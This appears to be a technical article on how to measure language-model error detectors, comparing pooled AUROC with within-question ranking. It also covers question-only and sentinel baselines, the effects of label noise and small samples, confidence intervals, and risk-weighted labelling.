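Falke and colleagues wanted to choose the best summary, so that fewer errors would reach readers. They scored summaries with entailment models, which estimate whether one sentence follows from another. They gave each summary sentence its highest score against any sentence in the article, then averaged these scores across the summary. In the 107 mixed sets, the summariser's own first choice was incorrect 42.1% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a random choice. The best entailment model, based on BERT, reduced the summariser's rate to 28.0%, but two of the five models did worse than the summariser's own ranking.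 ESIM reduced the rate slightly, to 39.3%, but on 100 new articles it raised the number of incorrect summaries from 26 to 29, a difference small enough to be chance.

Averaging the sentence scores may have worsened these models' results. Annotators marked a summary incorrect if any sentence was wrong, but an average can hide one bad sentence. A summary with sentence scores of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.40 averages 0.79, which is higher than the average for a summary with three scores of 0.75.

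Falke and colleagues also tested 373 pairs of summary sentences, one correct and one incorrect. With two candidates, finding the worst is the same task as finding the best, so this is a true worst-answer test:

| Scorer | Pairs in the right order | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.0% | 0 |
| DA | 57.4% | 0.15 |
| InferSent | 58.7% | 0.17 |
| SSE | 62.7% | 0.25 |
| BERT | 64.1% | 0.28 |
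| ESIM | 67.6% | 0.35 |
| People | 83.9% | 0.68 |

(Falke and colleagues counted tied scores as wrong.)

These models are long obsolete, but the human error rate is still useful. Crowdworkers put about one pair in six in the wrong order.

Honovich and colleagues used their 244 pairs to imitate whole dialogue systems, though they could have run the same test on them. They drew 350 conversations at a time, set the share of inconsistent replies between 5% and 25%, and checked whether average scores ranked the imitation systems correctly. Q² had a correlation of 0.98 with the human labels. A simpler entailment method had 0.92, even though it classified only 65.3% of single replies correctly on data where half were inconsistent. Averaging over hundreds of replies cancels out most of a scorer's mistakes, so a high system-level correlation is weak evidence that the scorer can find the worse of two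 replies.

The answer-perturbation study by Gharsallah and colleagues comes closer to the full procedure. It starts from 100 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a reference answer. A language model paraphrased each reference and then altered more and more of its facts, giving five versions in a known order. The scorers, which could all see the reference answer, had to rate them:

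| Method | Language model | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Prometheus 2 7B | 0.70 | 85% |
| Judge | Phi-4 14B | 0.81 | 91% |
| Judge | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.86 | 93% |
| Claims checked by an entailment model | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.94 | 97% |
| Claims checked by a language model (RAGAS) | GPT-4o-mini | 0.95 | 98% |

(The table drops the minus signs, which only reflect that scores fall as errors increase. The last column is calculated from tau, assuming that it was computed within each question and that tied scores were rare.)

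Gharsallah and colleagues conclude that methods which split answers into claims are better than judges. The fairest comparison is between the two Llama rows, which use the same model. But the test suits claim-splitting methods because each version of an answer keeps all the errors of the one before and adds more, so a method can recover the order by counting mismatches with the reference. Few users have a reference answer. Gharsallah and colleagues also describe an earlier study, FBI, in which judges missed the damage to altered answers more than half the time on average and did best when they had a reference. The experiments first appeared in a 2025 workshop paper, and newer models have since replaced those tested.

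Even a high tau doesn't show how often a scorer finds the worst answer. If a scorer ranks five answers correctly except for swapping the two worst, it misses the worst answer but gets a tau of 0.8, the same as if it had swapped only the two best and found the worst. The published ratings would be enough to calculate the worst-answer hit rate, which would be 20% for random guessing.

Wanner and colleagues report averages for each version of an answer rather than results for each query, but these averages are enough to calculate pairwise accuracy for one of their measures. The measure flags an answer if any claim vital to the query is unsupported. On queries with a single right answer, it flagged 89.5% of the falsified answers and 45.0% of the originals. For a yes-or-no flag, with ties counting half, pairwise accuracy is 0.5 plus half the difference between those two rates, or 72%. Between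 35% and 55% of the pairs must have been ties, in which the measure flagged both versions or neither. On open-ended queries, such as requests for a biography, pairwise accuracy was only 61%.

### Picking the best answer, and worst-at-k

Most current benchmarks with several answers per question test whether a scorer can find the best one. In *RewardBench 2*, one of four answers is correct, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. On its 475 factuality questions, the leading scorers listed in 2025 ranged from 67.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 87.2% for LMUnit, an evaluation model built on Qwen2.5 72B.

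These scores don't measure how often a scorer finds the worst answer. Three of the four answers are incorrect, so a random pick for "worst" is incorrect 75% of the time, and the labels don't rank the three incorrect answers against each other. A scorer can also be good at picking a good answer but bad at finding the worst one. In question 3 of the invented example, the scorer rated B safest, and 90% of B's claims were correct. But a user who relied on the scorer to remove the worst answer would have thrown away a perfect one and kept one in which 80% of the claims were wrong.

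*RewardBench 2* is a useful guide to how well a scorer chooses good answers. Malik and colleagues used 113 scorers to pick the best of 16 answers on seven other sets of tasks, and the results had a correlation of 0.87 with the scorers' averages on the benchmark. Its 102 "Ties" questions, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, cover a case that worst-answer tests usually drop, in which several answers are equally correct. A scorer does well on these questions if it ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one and gives the correct ones similar scores. The second requirement could be applied to error-free sets, where a large difference in risk scores has no justification.

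Worst-at-k is a different test, which measures the model that writes the answers rather than the scorer. It comes from HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The evaluator grades k answers to each question without using a risk score, keeps the lowest grade for each question, then averages these lowest grades. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), worst-case performance on HealthBench drops by a third.

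A low worst-at-k shows how much a good scorer could contribute. If five answers have an average grade of 0.60 and the worst has 0.40, removing the worst raises the average of the rest to 0.65. If all five have 0.60, even a perfect scorer can't raise the average.

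## Why a scorer can pass one test and fail the other

F1 and AUROC usually pool the answers to all questions. A scorer can do well on the pooled answers by detecting wrong answers or by detecting questions that tend to produce them, but only the first helps in a worst-answer test.

### A scorer that reads only the question

Suppose a language model answers 100 questions five times each. All five answers are correct for 90 of the questions, and three of the five are incorrect for the other 10. That makes 30 incorrect answers out of 500, an error rate of 6%. A scorer uses only the questions, not the answers. It gives every answer to those 10 questions a risk score of 1 and every other answer a score of 0.

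Fifty answers score 1, and 30 of them are incorrect. Flagging those 50 gives 100% recall, 60% precision, and an F1 on the incorrect class of 60 / (50 + 30) = 0.75, compared with 0.11 for flagging every answer. Each incorrect answer outranks the 450 correct answers to easy questions and ties with the 20 correct answers to hard ones, so AUROC is (450 + 10) / 470 = 0.98.

The same scorer does no better than chance on a worst-answer test. It gives all five answers to a hard question the same risk score, so it can only pick one at random. When three of the five are incorrect, it picks an incorrect answer 60% of the time.

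### Within-question AUROC

The within-question AUROC is the AUROC calculated separately for each question, so it measures only how well a scorer orders answers to the same question. It is defined only for questions with both correct and incorrect answers. The question-only scorer gets 0.5 on each of the 10 hard questions and no value on the other 90.

Researchers average this measure over questions in two ways. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives every question the same weight. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) weights each task by its number of correct–incorrect pairs, which makes the measure the same as pairwise ordering accuracy. With 100 answers per question, a question with one wrong answer has 99 such pairs and a question with 50 wrong answers has 2,500,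 so weighting by pairs gives the most weight to questions that the model gets right about half the time.

The pooled AUROC is itself a weighted average. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes it as

pooled AUROC = w × within-question AUROC + (1 − w) × between-question AUROC,

where w is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which both answers belong to the same question, and the within-question AUROC is the version weighted by pairs. In the example, only 60 of the 14,100 pairs come from the same question, so w is 0.4%. Ordering all 60 correctly, instead of getting half of them right, would add just 0.002 to the pooled AUROC.

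Collecting more answers per question doesn't solve this. If every question has the same number of answers, w cannot exceed 1 divided by the number of questions. If each question has only one answer, w is zero and the pooled AUROC contains no same-question comparisons.

### A scorer with a shifting scale

The opposite failure is also possible. We can divide the questions behind the same 500 answers into ten groups, each with nine easy questions and one hard one. A second scorer gives every correct answer a risk score of 0.0 in the first group, 0.1 in the second, and so on up to 0.9 in the tenth. It gives each incorrect answer 0.05 more than the correct answers to the same question.

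This scorer orders every candidate set perfectly, but no single threshold works for all of them. An incorrect answer with a score of 0.25 scores lower than every correct answer in the seven groups whose scores start at 0.3 or higher. The best threshold for F1 is just above 0.9, where the scorer catches three of the 30 errors and raises no false alarms. Lowering it to just above 0.8 would catch three more errors but add 47 false alarms.

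| Measure | Question-only scorer | Scorer with a shifting scale |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled AUROC | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Best incorrect-class F1 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Within-question AUROC | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Worst-answer hit rate on the 10 hard questions (chance: 60%) | 60% | 100% |

A user who has all five answers could fix the second scorer by subtracting the lowest score in each set, which would give every correct answer a score of 0. Real scores vary among correct answers, so this fix would rarely work as well. It would also hide the errors in a set where all the answers are equally wrong.

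The scale of the scores can shift with the kind of text. Zhou and colleagues measured language models' certainty about each token they wrote, and found that it was higher on average for digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation than for ordinary words. An answer made up mostly of formulas may therefore look more likely to be correct than one in prose, whether or not it is.

Pooling can even reverse the ranking of two scorers. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) cites this risk in explaining why it doesn't use pooled AUROC as its main result. On FELM, pooling reversed the ranking of perplexity and the word-pair scorer from Qiao and colleagues.

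### Translation metrics that never see the translation

The clearest evidence comes from machine translation, where researchers use automatic metrics to score translations. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) ranks these metrics by how well they agree with human scores. Several systems translate each source segment (a sentence or paragraph), so the segment corresponds to a question and its translations to the candidate answers.

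In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) suspected that WMT's method rewarded metrics for recognising segments that are hard to translate. A metric could learn, for example, that sentences with many names tend to get low human scores, and then mark down every translation of such a sentence, good or bad.

To test this, Perrella and colleagues built three "sentinel" metrics that lack information a proper metric needs. The first reads only the source segment, the second only a human reference translation, and the third only the translation being scored. All three use the same multilingual language model, which the team trained to predict human scores from the 2017–2022 competitions.

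They added the sentinels to the 2023 competition's Chinese-to-English data and calculated each metric's correlation with the human scores in three ways. The first uses no grouping and calculates one correlation over all translations. The second groups by system, calculating a correlation for each translation system's output and averaging the results. The third groups by segment and does the same for the translations of each segment.

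| Metric | Rank, no grouping | Rank, by system | Rank, by segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-Ensemble | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sentinel: translation only | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Sentinel: source only | 4 | 3 | 14 |
| Sentinel: reference only | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| COMET | 9 | 12 | 4 |
| BLEURT-20 | 10 | 13 | 4 |
| eBLEU | 24 | 24 | 10 |

(Metrics share a rank if the differences between them are not statistically significant. The lowest rank is 24 in the first two columns and 14 in the last.)

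The source-only metric gives every translation of a segment the same score, so it cannot be used to distinguish a good translation from a bad one. Without grouping, it still ranked above COMET and BLEURT-20, two strong baselines, and above GEMBA-MQM, which uses GPT-4 as a judge. Grouping by segment moved the source-only metric to last place and put GEMBA-MQM in a tie for first. Grouping by system didn't help, because one system's translations come from many segments.

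Perrella and colleagues think GEMBA-MQM gained from the change because GPT-4 wasn't trained to imitate these human scores, so it had less chance than metrics trained on them to learn which segments get low scores. XCOMET-Ensemble correlated at 0.75 with the source-only metric but only 0.65 with the human scores. The two metrics share a similar design and much of their training data, which probably explains some of the agreement. XCOMET-Ensemble still came second when scores were grouped by segment, so it must also be able to compare translations.

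According to *Ties Matter*, WMT traditionally grouped by segment, switched to no grouping in 2021 and used all three methods in 2022. The 2021 organisers argued that grouping gives an incomplete evaluation. Perrella and colleagues accept that only the ungrouped correlation tests whether a metric can recognise good and bad translations in absolute terms, but they recommend grouping by segment because of the unfairness they found. In 2023 WMT used both an ungrouped correlation and a grouped measure. *Training and Meta-Evaluating Machine Translation Evaluation Metrics at the Paragraph Level* (2023) describes the grouped measure, which calculates pairwise accuracy among the translations of each segment and then averages over segments.

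Grouped measures need a baseline too. In the WMT 2024 results that *MetaMetrics-MT* (2024) reports, the source-only metric had a segment-level pairwise accuracy of 0.515, the same as BLEU, an old word-overlap metric. This accuracy uses the tie rule proposed in *Ties Matter*, which counts a tied pair as correct when the human scores are also equal, so a metric that ties every pair still scores well if equal human scores are common. The usual procedure also sets how close two scores must be to count as tied, using whichever threshold gives each metric its highest accuracy on the test data. Any metric can then match the source-only score by treating every pair as a tie, and BLEU did no better.

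Researchers have since used the sentinels to check the evaluation measures themselves. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025), which proposes another segment-level measure, says a good measure should rank the sentinels low. It describes the translation-only sentinel as especially useful because its scores can differ between translations of the same segment.

### Tests on language-model answers

Three studies from 2026 make the same comparison for language models. Zhou and colleagues had five models repeatedly answer competition mathematics problems and graduate-level science questions. One of their scores, the logit gap, measures how much more probable the model's top choice for each token was than its twentieth, averaged over the answer. The score ranked the correct answer above the incorrect one in 80% of correct–incorrect pairs from different questions, but in only 58% of pairs from the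 same question. Because 99% of the pairs came from different questions, the pooled AUROC was 0.80.

The gap was in the same direction in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and score. Its size depends partly on questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong, which a within-question test leaves out. When Zhou and colleagues dropped those questions and measured how well average certainty ranked the rest by difficulty, the result fell from 0.74 to 0.67. The within-question AUROC, weighting each question equally, was 0.62, and the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance.

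Bulut rebuilt a published type of detector that uses the model's internal values after four tokens to predict whether an answer will be correct. The data came from 128 mathematics problems with 256 answers each. The detector's pooled AUROC was 0.85, close to the published result. Within the 22 problems that had enough correct and incorrect answers, its AUROC was 0.50.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied AI agents that repeatedly attempted the same tasks, mostly programming ones. Each run corresponds to an answer here, and the researchers compared only runs by the same model on the same task. They gave each of about 80,000 runs a risk score equal to the failure rate for its model and task, without looking at the run itself.

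| Scorer | Material | Pooled AUROC | Within-question AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | mathematics and science answers | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Internal values after four tokens | mathematics answers | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Predictor that reads an agent's first five turns | programming tasks | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Failure rate for the model and task | programming tasks | 0.95 | 0.50 |

(Bulut's two figures come from different subsets of the answers.)

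In some settings, scorers can distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question. The agent predictor reached 0.65 after 20 turns, though by then more than half of the runs had ended and left the test. Zhou and colleagues found that certainty near the end of an answer was more useful for comparing answers to one question than certainty at the start. The model also matters, since the logit gap had a within-question AUROC of 0.67 for Qwen3-8B and 0.53 for GPT-OSS-20B.

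*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It compared attempts only on questions that the same number of other models had solved. A model's stated confidence still had an AUROC of 0.74, averaged over nine benchmarks and four models, and the paper's own method reached 0.79. This comparison is less strict than one between answers to the same question, because three other models give only four levels of difficulty, and two questions at the same level can still differ a great deal.

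There is little direct evidence for ordinary factual questions, especially for long answers. The three same-question studies cover mathematics, science and agent tasks, where a program can usually check the result. Two other studies from 2026 cover factual answers, but they mostly examine scoring one answer at a time.

In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compared ways of scoring the claims in long answers. They sampled several more answers to each question and measured how well these supported each claim in the original answer. The simplest approach, checking each claim directly against the full text of the other answers, did at least as well as more complex ones. Removing low-confidence claims also made the answers more factual.

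These methods produce several answers per question but use the extra ones only to judge the original. Labelling and scoring every answer would provide the data for a worst-answer test. Using one threshold to remove claims also depends on scores meaning the same thing across topics. If a model's answers vary more about chemistry than about geography, the threshold could remove correct claims about chemistry and leave false ones about geography.

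The other study is *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026). Its main test has one answer to each of 998 questions, so it contains no same-question pairs. But an earlier experiment in the paper shows how a poor scale can make a scorer perform worse without changing the order of the answers.

In that experiment, two language models answered questions and stated their confidence. Feng and colleagues then chose among rules for converting stated confidence into a probability, using labels that counted an answer as correct only if it matched a reference exactly. These labels marked 42% of the correct answers in the test data as wrong, and the rules chosen with them made confidence too low. When only answers with at least 0.8 confidence were accepted, using the chosen rules instead of the original confidence meant accepting 57 fewer correct answers per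 100 and rejecting only 8 more wrong ones. A repeat on new questions found a smaller loss that could have been due to chance.

Most of the chosen rules were curves that raise or lower confidence without reordering the answers, though some can create ties. Apart from ties, such a rule does not change which of several answers from one model looks worst. A worst-answer test would therefore not have detected a change that made the system withhold more than half of its answers.

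### Choosing the test to fit the use

Pooled scores suit decisions about single answers, such as whether to flag an answer, withhold it or send it to a person. Recognising hard questions helps with these decisions. If a company withheld every answer that the question-only scorer flagged, it would block all 30 errors, along with 20 correct answers. But the scorer would not help an editor find the errors among those 50 answers.

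Within-question scores suit choices among answers to the same question, such as showing the best one or discarding the worst. They also suit deciding whether to stop an agent and restart the same task, since the task will be just as hard on the new attempt. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed budget and found that stopping runs early helped only if the within-task AUROC was at least 0.84 to 0.93. Early predictors reached only 0.50 to 0.55. Using the budget on tasks more likely to succeed worked better than stopping runs.

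A system can use both kinds of information if it applies each to the right decision. Zhou and colleagues used certainty in the first 1,000 tokens to decide how many answers to generate for each question, which cut token use by 82% and lowered accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. They then chose the final answer by a vote that gave more weight to answers with high certainty in their last 500 tokens, which raised accuracy by 1.1 points, to 79.5%.

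### Adding a question-only baseline

Any pooled score for a detector should appear beside the score of a baseline that uses only the question. The baseline can be a classifier trained on question text to predict whether the model will answer incorrectly, then tested on new questions. It can also be a judge that is given the question without the answer and asked how likely an error is. If the detector has a pooled AUROC of 0.85 and the baseline has 0.84, the pooled result is little evidence that the detector can recognise a wrong answer.

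A weak baseline doesn't rule out question difficulty as the explanation, because the baseline may be bad at predicting difficulty. On the programming runs, a classifier that used the task description and the repository name had a pooled AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.95 using actual failure rates.

When each question has several labelled answers, a stronger baseline scores each answer by the share of the other answers to that question that are incorrect. The answer's own label is left out because it is the result the baseline is meant to predict. Bulut scored about 192,000 DeepSeek-R1 answers this way and got an AUROC of 0.87. Published AUROCs for detectors based on internal values range from 0.79 to 0.95.

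Bulut points out that leaving out an answer's own label reverses the ranking within a question. Suppose three of five answers are incorrect. For an incorrect answer, two of the other four are incorrect, so its risk score is 0.50. For a correct answer, three of the other four are incorrect, so its score is 0.75. Every incorrect answer then gets a lower risk score than every correct one, and the within-question AUROC is 0 instead of 0.5. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues avoid this by leaving the label out only for the pooled score and using the plain failure rate within tasks.

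Even with one answer per question, a researcher can test whether adding the detector's score to the baseline improves the predictions. Bulut tried this with signals from the first 512 tokens of an answer. The baseline used each problem's difficulty level, topic and wording, and had an AUROC of 0.83. Adding the signals raised it to 0.85, but the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from −0.05 to +0.17, so the result is consistent with either a useful gain or none.

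## How label mistakes and small samples distort the results

A detector's score depends on the labels as well as on the detector. Suppose annotators label 1,000 items, of which 50 are incorrect. They mark 3% of the 950 correct items as incorrect and miss 10% of the 50 incorrect ones. On average, they label 73.5 items as incorrect, but only 45 of those are real errors, so about 39% of the "incorrect" labels are wrong.

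A perfect detector would flag exactly the 50 real errors. Scored against these labels, it has 45 true positives, 5 false positives and 28.5 false negatives, which gives an incorrect-class F1 of 90 / (90 + 5 + 28.5) = 0.73. Its accuracy is still 96.7%, because only 33.5 of the 1,000 labels are wrong.

The same annotators do much less damage when errors are common:

| Error rate | "Incorrect" labels that are false | F1 of a perfect detector | Accuracy of a perfect detector |
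|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 20% | 12% | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 5% | 39% | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| 2% | 62% | 0.53 | 0.97 |

When 5% of answers are incorrect, most of the loss in F1 comes from the 3% of correct answers that annotators label incorrect, because there are 19 times as many correct answers as incorrect ones. If annotators made only this mistake, a perfect detector would score 0.78. If their only mistake were labeling 10% of the incorrect answers correct, it would score 0.95.

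High agreement between annotators doesn't rule this problem out. Two annotators read 80 conversations for Zhang and colleagues and agreed on 90% of them, but one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with only 8 in common. Scoring one annotator as a detector against the other would give an F1 of 16/24 = 0.67.

Label mistakes can also inflate the score of a bad detector that makes the same mistakes. Suppose detector D flags 36 of the 45 real errors that the annotators marked, along with 20 of the correct items that they mislabelled as errors. Measured against the annotators' labels, its F1 is 0.86, which is higher than the perfect detector's 0.73. Measured against the correct labels, D's F1 is only 0.68.

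### Label quality in published tests

Something similar happened in tests of uncertainty scores. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) tested six scorers on two language models' answers to three question sets, and labelled the answers in two ways. The first method counted an answer as incorrect if it scored below 0.3 on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with a reference answer. In the second, GPT-4o-mini judged whether the answer was right.

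Switching from word overlap to the judge lowered 28 of the 36 AUROCs and raised eight. The largest drop was for perplexity on Mistral 7B's answers to NQ-Open, a set of Google queries, where AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, dividing by the lower score, but relative to the original score it is 31%. On the same answers, semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, rose from fourth to first in the ranking.

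Word overlap penalises long answers, since most of their words can't match a short reference. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3, whether or not they were right. Some scorers also depended heavily on length. Eigenscore, which compares a model's internal values across several answers, correlated with length at 0.83 for one model and 0.89 for the other. When the labels come from word overlap, such a scorer can do well because it also rates long answers as more likely to be wrong.

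Answer length was still a strong signal of errors with the judge's labels, because incorrect answers tended to be longer. In a test that gave the models example answers first, the average length of several answers from Mistral had a mean AUROC of 0.713. Only one of the five complex scorers compared, semantic entropy, did better, at 0.732. On Llama's answers, the variation in length reached 0.751, and the best scorer reached 0.784. If a scorer can't beat answer length, its results are weak evidence that it recognises errors.

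The judge's labels are imperfect too. When people checked 200 answers, the judge had a recall of 0.96 on the incorrect ones but a precision of 0.74. Word overlap had the same recall and a precision of 0.40. Janiak and colleagues chose these answers to include many on which the two methods disagreed, so the figures don't represent a typical set of labels. But they suggest that both methods err mostly by marking correct answers as incorrect, which is the more damaging mistake when incorrect answers are rare.

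Labels can be wrong when the labeller checks an answer for faithfulness to the reference answer but the test is about factuality. The labeller may then mark a correct answer as incorrect because it adds a true detail. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compared labels from automatic judges with human labels for 900 answers. For most combinations of judge and answering model, the judge's labels were closer to the human ones when it was told to look for factual mistakes instead of missing support.

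A claim audit from October 2026 found the same imbalance in VeriScore, a tool that extracts claims from long answers and checks each against ten web search results. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) used it in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* to compare five ways of training language models to make fewer false statements. For the audit, two of the researchers labelled 300 of the claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts.

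Where the two researchers agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. So about a third of its "unsupported" labels were wrong, close to the 39% in the invented example. The audit counted a rejection as correct even when the evidence was inconclusive. The researchers agreed on only 78% of the claims, so these figures leave out many of the harder cases.

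### How many incorrect items a test needs

Even perfect labels leave uncertainty if there are few errors to find. Suppose a detector catches 35 of the 50 incorrect items in a test, a recall of 0.70. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for its recall on all items of that kind. For an observed share p of n items, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

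If a detector catches 35 of 50 incorrect items, its recall is 0.70, with a 95% Wilson confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.81. Adding 10,000 correct items to the test set would not narrow this interval, because recall depends only on the incorrect items. It would only make the estimate of the false-alarm rate more precise.

| Incorrect items | 95% interval for a recall of 0.70 | Items to label at a 5% error rate | Items to label at a 1% error rate |
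|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.48 to 0.85 | 400 | 2,000 |
| 50 | 0.56 to 0.81 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 200 | 0.63 to 0.76 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| 800 | 0.67 to 0.73 | 16,000 | 80,000 |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many incorrect items. For precision, n is the number of flags.

An evaluator can calculate an interval for F1 from intersection-over-union, J = TP / (TP + FP + FN). Unlike F1, J is a simple share of items, so the evaluator can calculate its Wilson interval and convert each end with F1 = 2J / (1 + J). For detector B from the 1,000-answer example, J is 60/140 = 0.43, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.51. The interval for B's F1 of 0.60 is therefore 0.52 to 0.68.

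### Resampling whole questions

These intervals are valid only if the items are independent, and claims from the same answer rarely are. If a model confuses two people with the same name, it may get five facts wrong at once, and a detector that picks up the confusion will probably catch all five errors. Suppose the 50 incorrect items are five claims from each of ten answers, and the detector catches either all or none of the errors in an answer. If it catches the errors in seven answers, the effective sample is ten answers, not 50 claims, so the interval for its recall runs from 0.40 to 0.89 instead of 0.56 to 0.81.

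Real data usually fall between these extremes. Resampling whole questions, a form of the bootstrap, allows for the dependence without anyone having to measure it:

1. From a test with N questions, draw N questions at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep every answer and claim that belongs to each drawn question.
3. Add up the counts and calculate recall, F1 or any other score.
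4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the scores.

Resampling claims one by one would break up the groups and make the interval too narrow. Answers to the same question should also stay together. Valjakka and colleagues labelled 900 answers, but these came from three models answering the same 300 questions. If the models tend to fail on the same questions, the number of independent cases is closer to 300. Amatya and colleagues reduced this problem in their audit by taking at most one claim from each response.

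Resampling can't make up for having too few questions with errors. If all the errors come from three questions in a large test, about 5% of the resamples will contain no errors, so their recall will be undefined.

### Comparing two detectors on the same items

Two detectors can have overlapping intervals even when the data show a difference between them. Suppose detector E catches 35 of the 50 incorrect items and detector F catches 43. Their intervals are 0.56 to 0.81 and 0.74 to 0.93. If both detectors ran on the same items, the evaluator can also count the errors that only one of them caught:

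| | Caught by both | Only by E | Only by F | By neither | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar detectors | 34 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 0.02 |
| Different detectors | 28 | 7 | 15 | 0 | 0.13 |

The p-values come from McNemar's exact test, which uses only the items on which the detectors disagree. If E and F were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the correct one on any of those items. A split at least as uneven as 9 to 1 would then occur about 2% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 15 to 7 about 13% of the time. Recall is 0.70 and 0.86 in both rows, so separate confidence intervals for the two detectors can't distinguish these cases.

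Running McNemar's test on all 1,000 items would compare accuracy, and the correct items would dominate the result. An evaluator learns more by testing the incorrect items for a difference in recall and the correct items for a difference in false alarms. To compare F1, the evaluator can repeatedly resample whole questions, score both detectors on each resample, and compute an interval for the difference. Resampling whole questions also accounts for the relationship between claims from the same question.

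Pairing gave a clearer result when Amatya and colleagues retested a model trained with FactAlign, one of the five methods. When they scored it and its base model separately, it appeared to gain 2.72 points on a measure of factual content. But scoring a single model twice on 64 prompts had produced a difference of 1.51 points, with an interval from −2.05 to +5.04, so the gain could have been noise. When they scored both models together on the same 190 prompts, the gain was almost the same, at 2.68 points, but its interval was 1.28 to 4.15, which excludes zero.

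Some of the noise comes from the detectors. In their study of fact-checking systems, *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) found that identical requests could get different verdicts. Running each detector several times shows whether the difference between two detectors is larger than the difference between runs of the same detector.

### Estimating recall with fewer labels

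Labelling only the items a detector flags takes the least work and measures its precision. It can't measure recall, because nobody has looked for errors among the items the detector passed. Labelling a random sample measures both, but at a 3% error rate, a sample of 650 items would include only about 20 errors.

Risk-weighted sampling labels a larger share of the items with high risk scores, then corrects for doing so. Each labelled item counts as 1 divided by its probability of selection. If annotators label one in 20 of the low-risk items, for example, each of those stands for 20. Suppose a scorer sorts 10,000 answers into three groups, and the detector flags the high-risk group:

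| Risk | Answers | Labelled | Weight | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (flagged) | 500 | 100 | 5 | 40 | 200 |
| Medium | 1,500 | 150 | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| Low | 8,000 | 400 | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| All | 10,000 | 650 | | 48 | 300 |

The estimated error rate is 3%. Annotators found errors in 40 of the 100 flagged outputs they checked, so precision is 40%. After weighting the sample to represent all outputs, the estimated number of errors is 300, of which the detector flagged 200, so recall is 67%. The detector flagged 500 outputs in total, so F1 is 2 × 200 / (500 + 300) = 0.50. Without the weights, recall would appear to be 40/48 = 83%, because annotators checked a larger share of flagged outputs than of unflagged ones.

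Compared with labeling 650 answers chosen at random, this design cuts the standard error of precision from about 0.09 to 0.04. The standard error of recall falls only from about 0.11 to 0.08, since most of the uncertainty about recall comes from the errors that the detector missed. Each error found in the low-risk group adds 20 to the estimated total number of errors. Estimated recall would be 77% if annotators had found none there and 59% if they had found four. Using nearly all the labels on suspicious items is therefore a mistake, and every item needs some chance of selection.

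Labeling mistakes in the low-risk group are especially harmful. If annotators marked 3% of correct answers as incorrect, they would add about 12 mislabeled answers to the two real errors in that group. With similar mistakes in the other groups, estimated recall would fall from 67% to about 35%. Rechecking the 14 or so low-risk answers marked incorrect would take little time and remove most of this distortion.

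The VeriScore audit results also need to be weighted, because the audit included similar numbers of accepted and rejected claims. In biographies by the untrained base model, VeriScore rejected 57% of the claims. If 65% of the rejected claims and 3% of the accepted ones were unsupported, about 38% of all the claims would be unsupported. This is a rough estimate, because the 65% and 3% rates come from several models and only from claims on which the researchers agreed.

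### Recovering the error rate from the flag rate

An evaluator who knows a detector's recall r and false-alarm rate f can estimate the error rate in new data without labelling any of it. The detector flags a share r of the incorrect items and a share f of the correct ones, so its flag rate is πr + (1 − π)f. Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

π = (flag rate − f) / (r − f).

For example, a detector with r = 0.70 and f = 0.05 flags 8.25% of items when 5% are incorrect. The formula gives (0.0825 − 0.05) / 0.65 = 0.05, which is the true rate.

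When errors are rare, most flags are false alarms, and the numerator is the small difference between two similar numbers. A slight mistake in f can then change the answer a great deal:

| True error rate | Flag rate | Estimate if f is taken as 4% | Estimate if f is taken as 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.5% | 50.8% | 49.2% |
| 5% | 8.25% | 6.4% | 3.5% |
| 1% | 5.65% | 2.5% | −0.5% |

(The true false-alarm rate is 5% throughout.)

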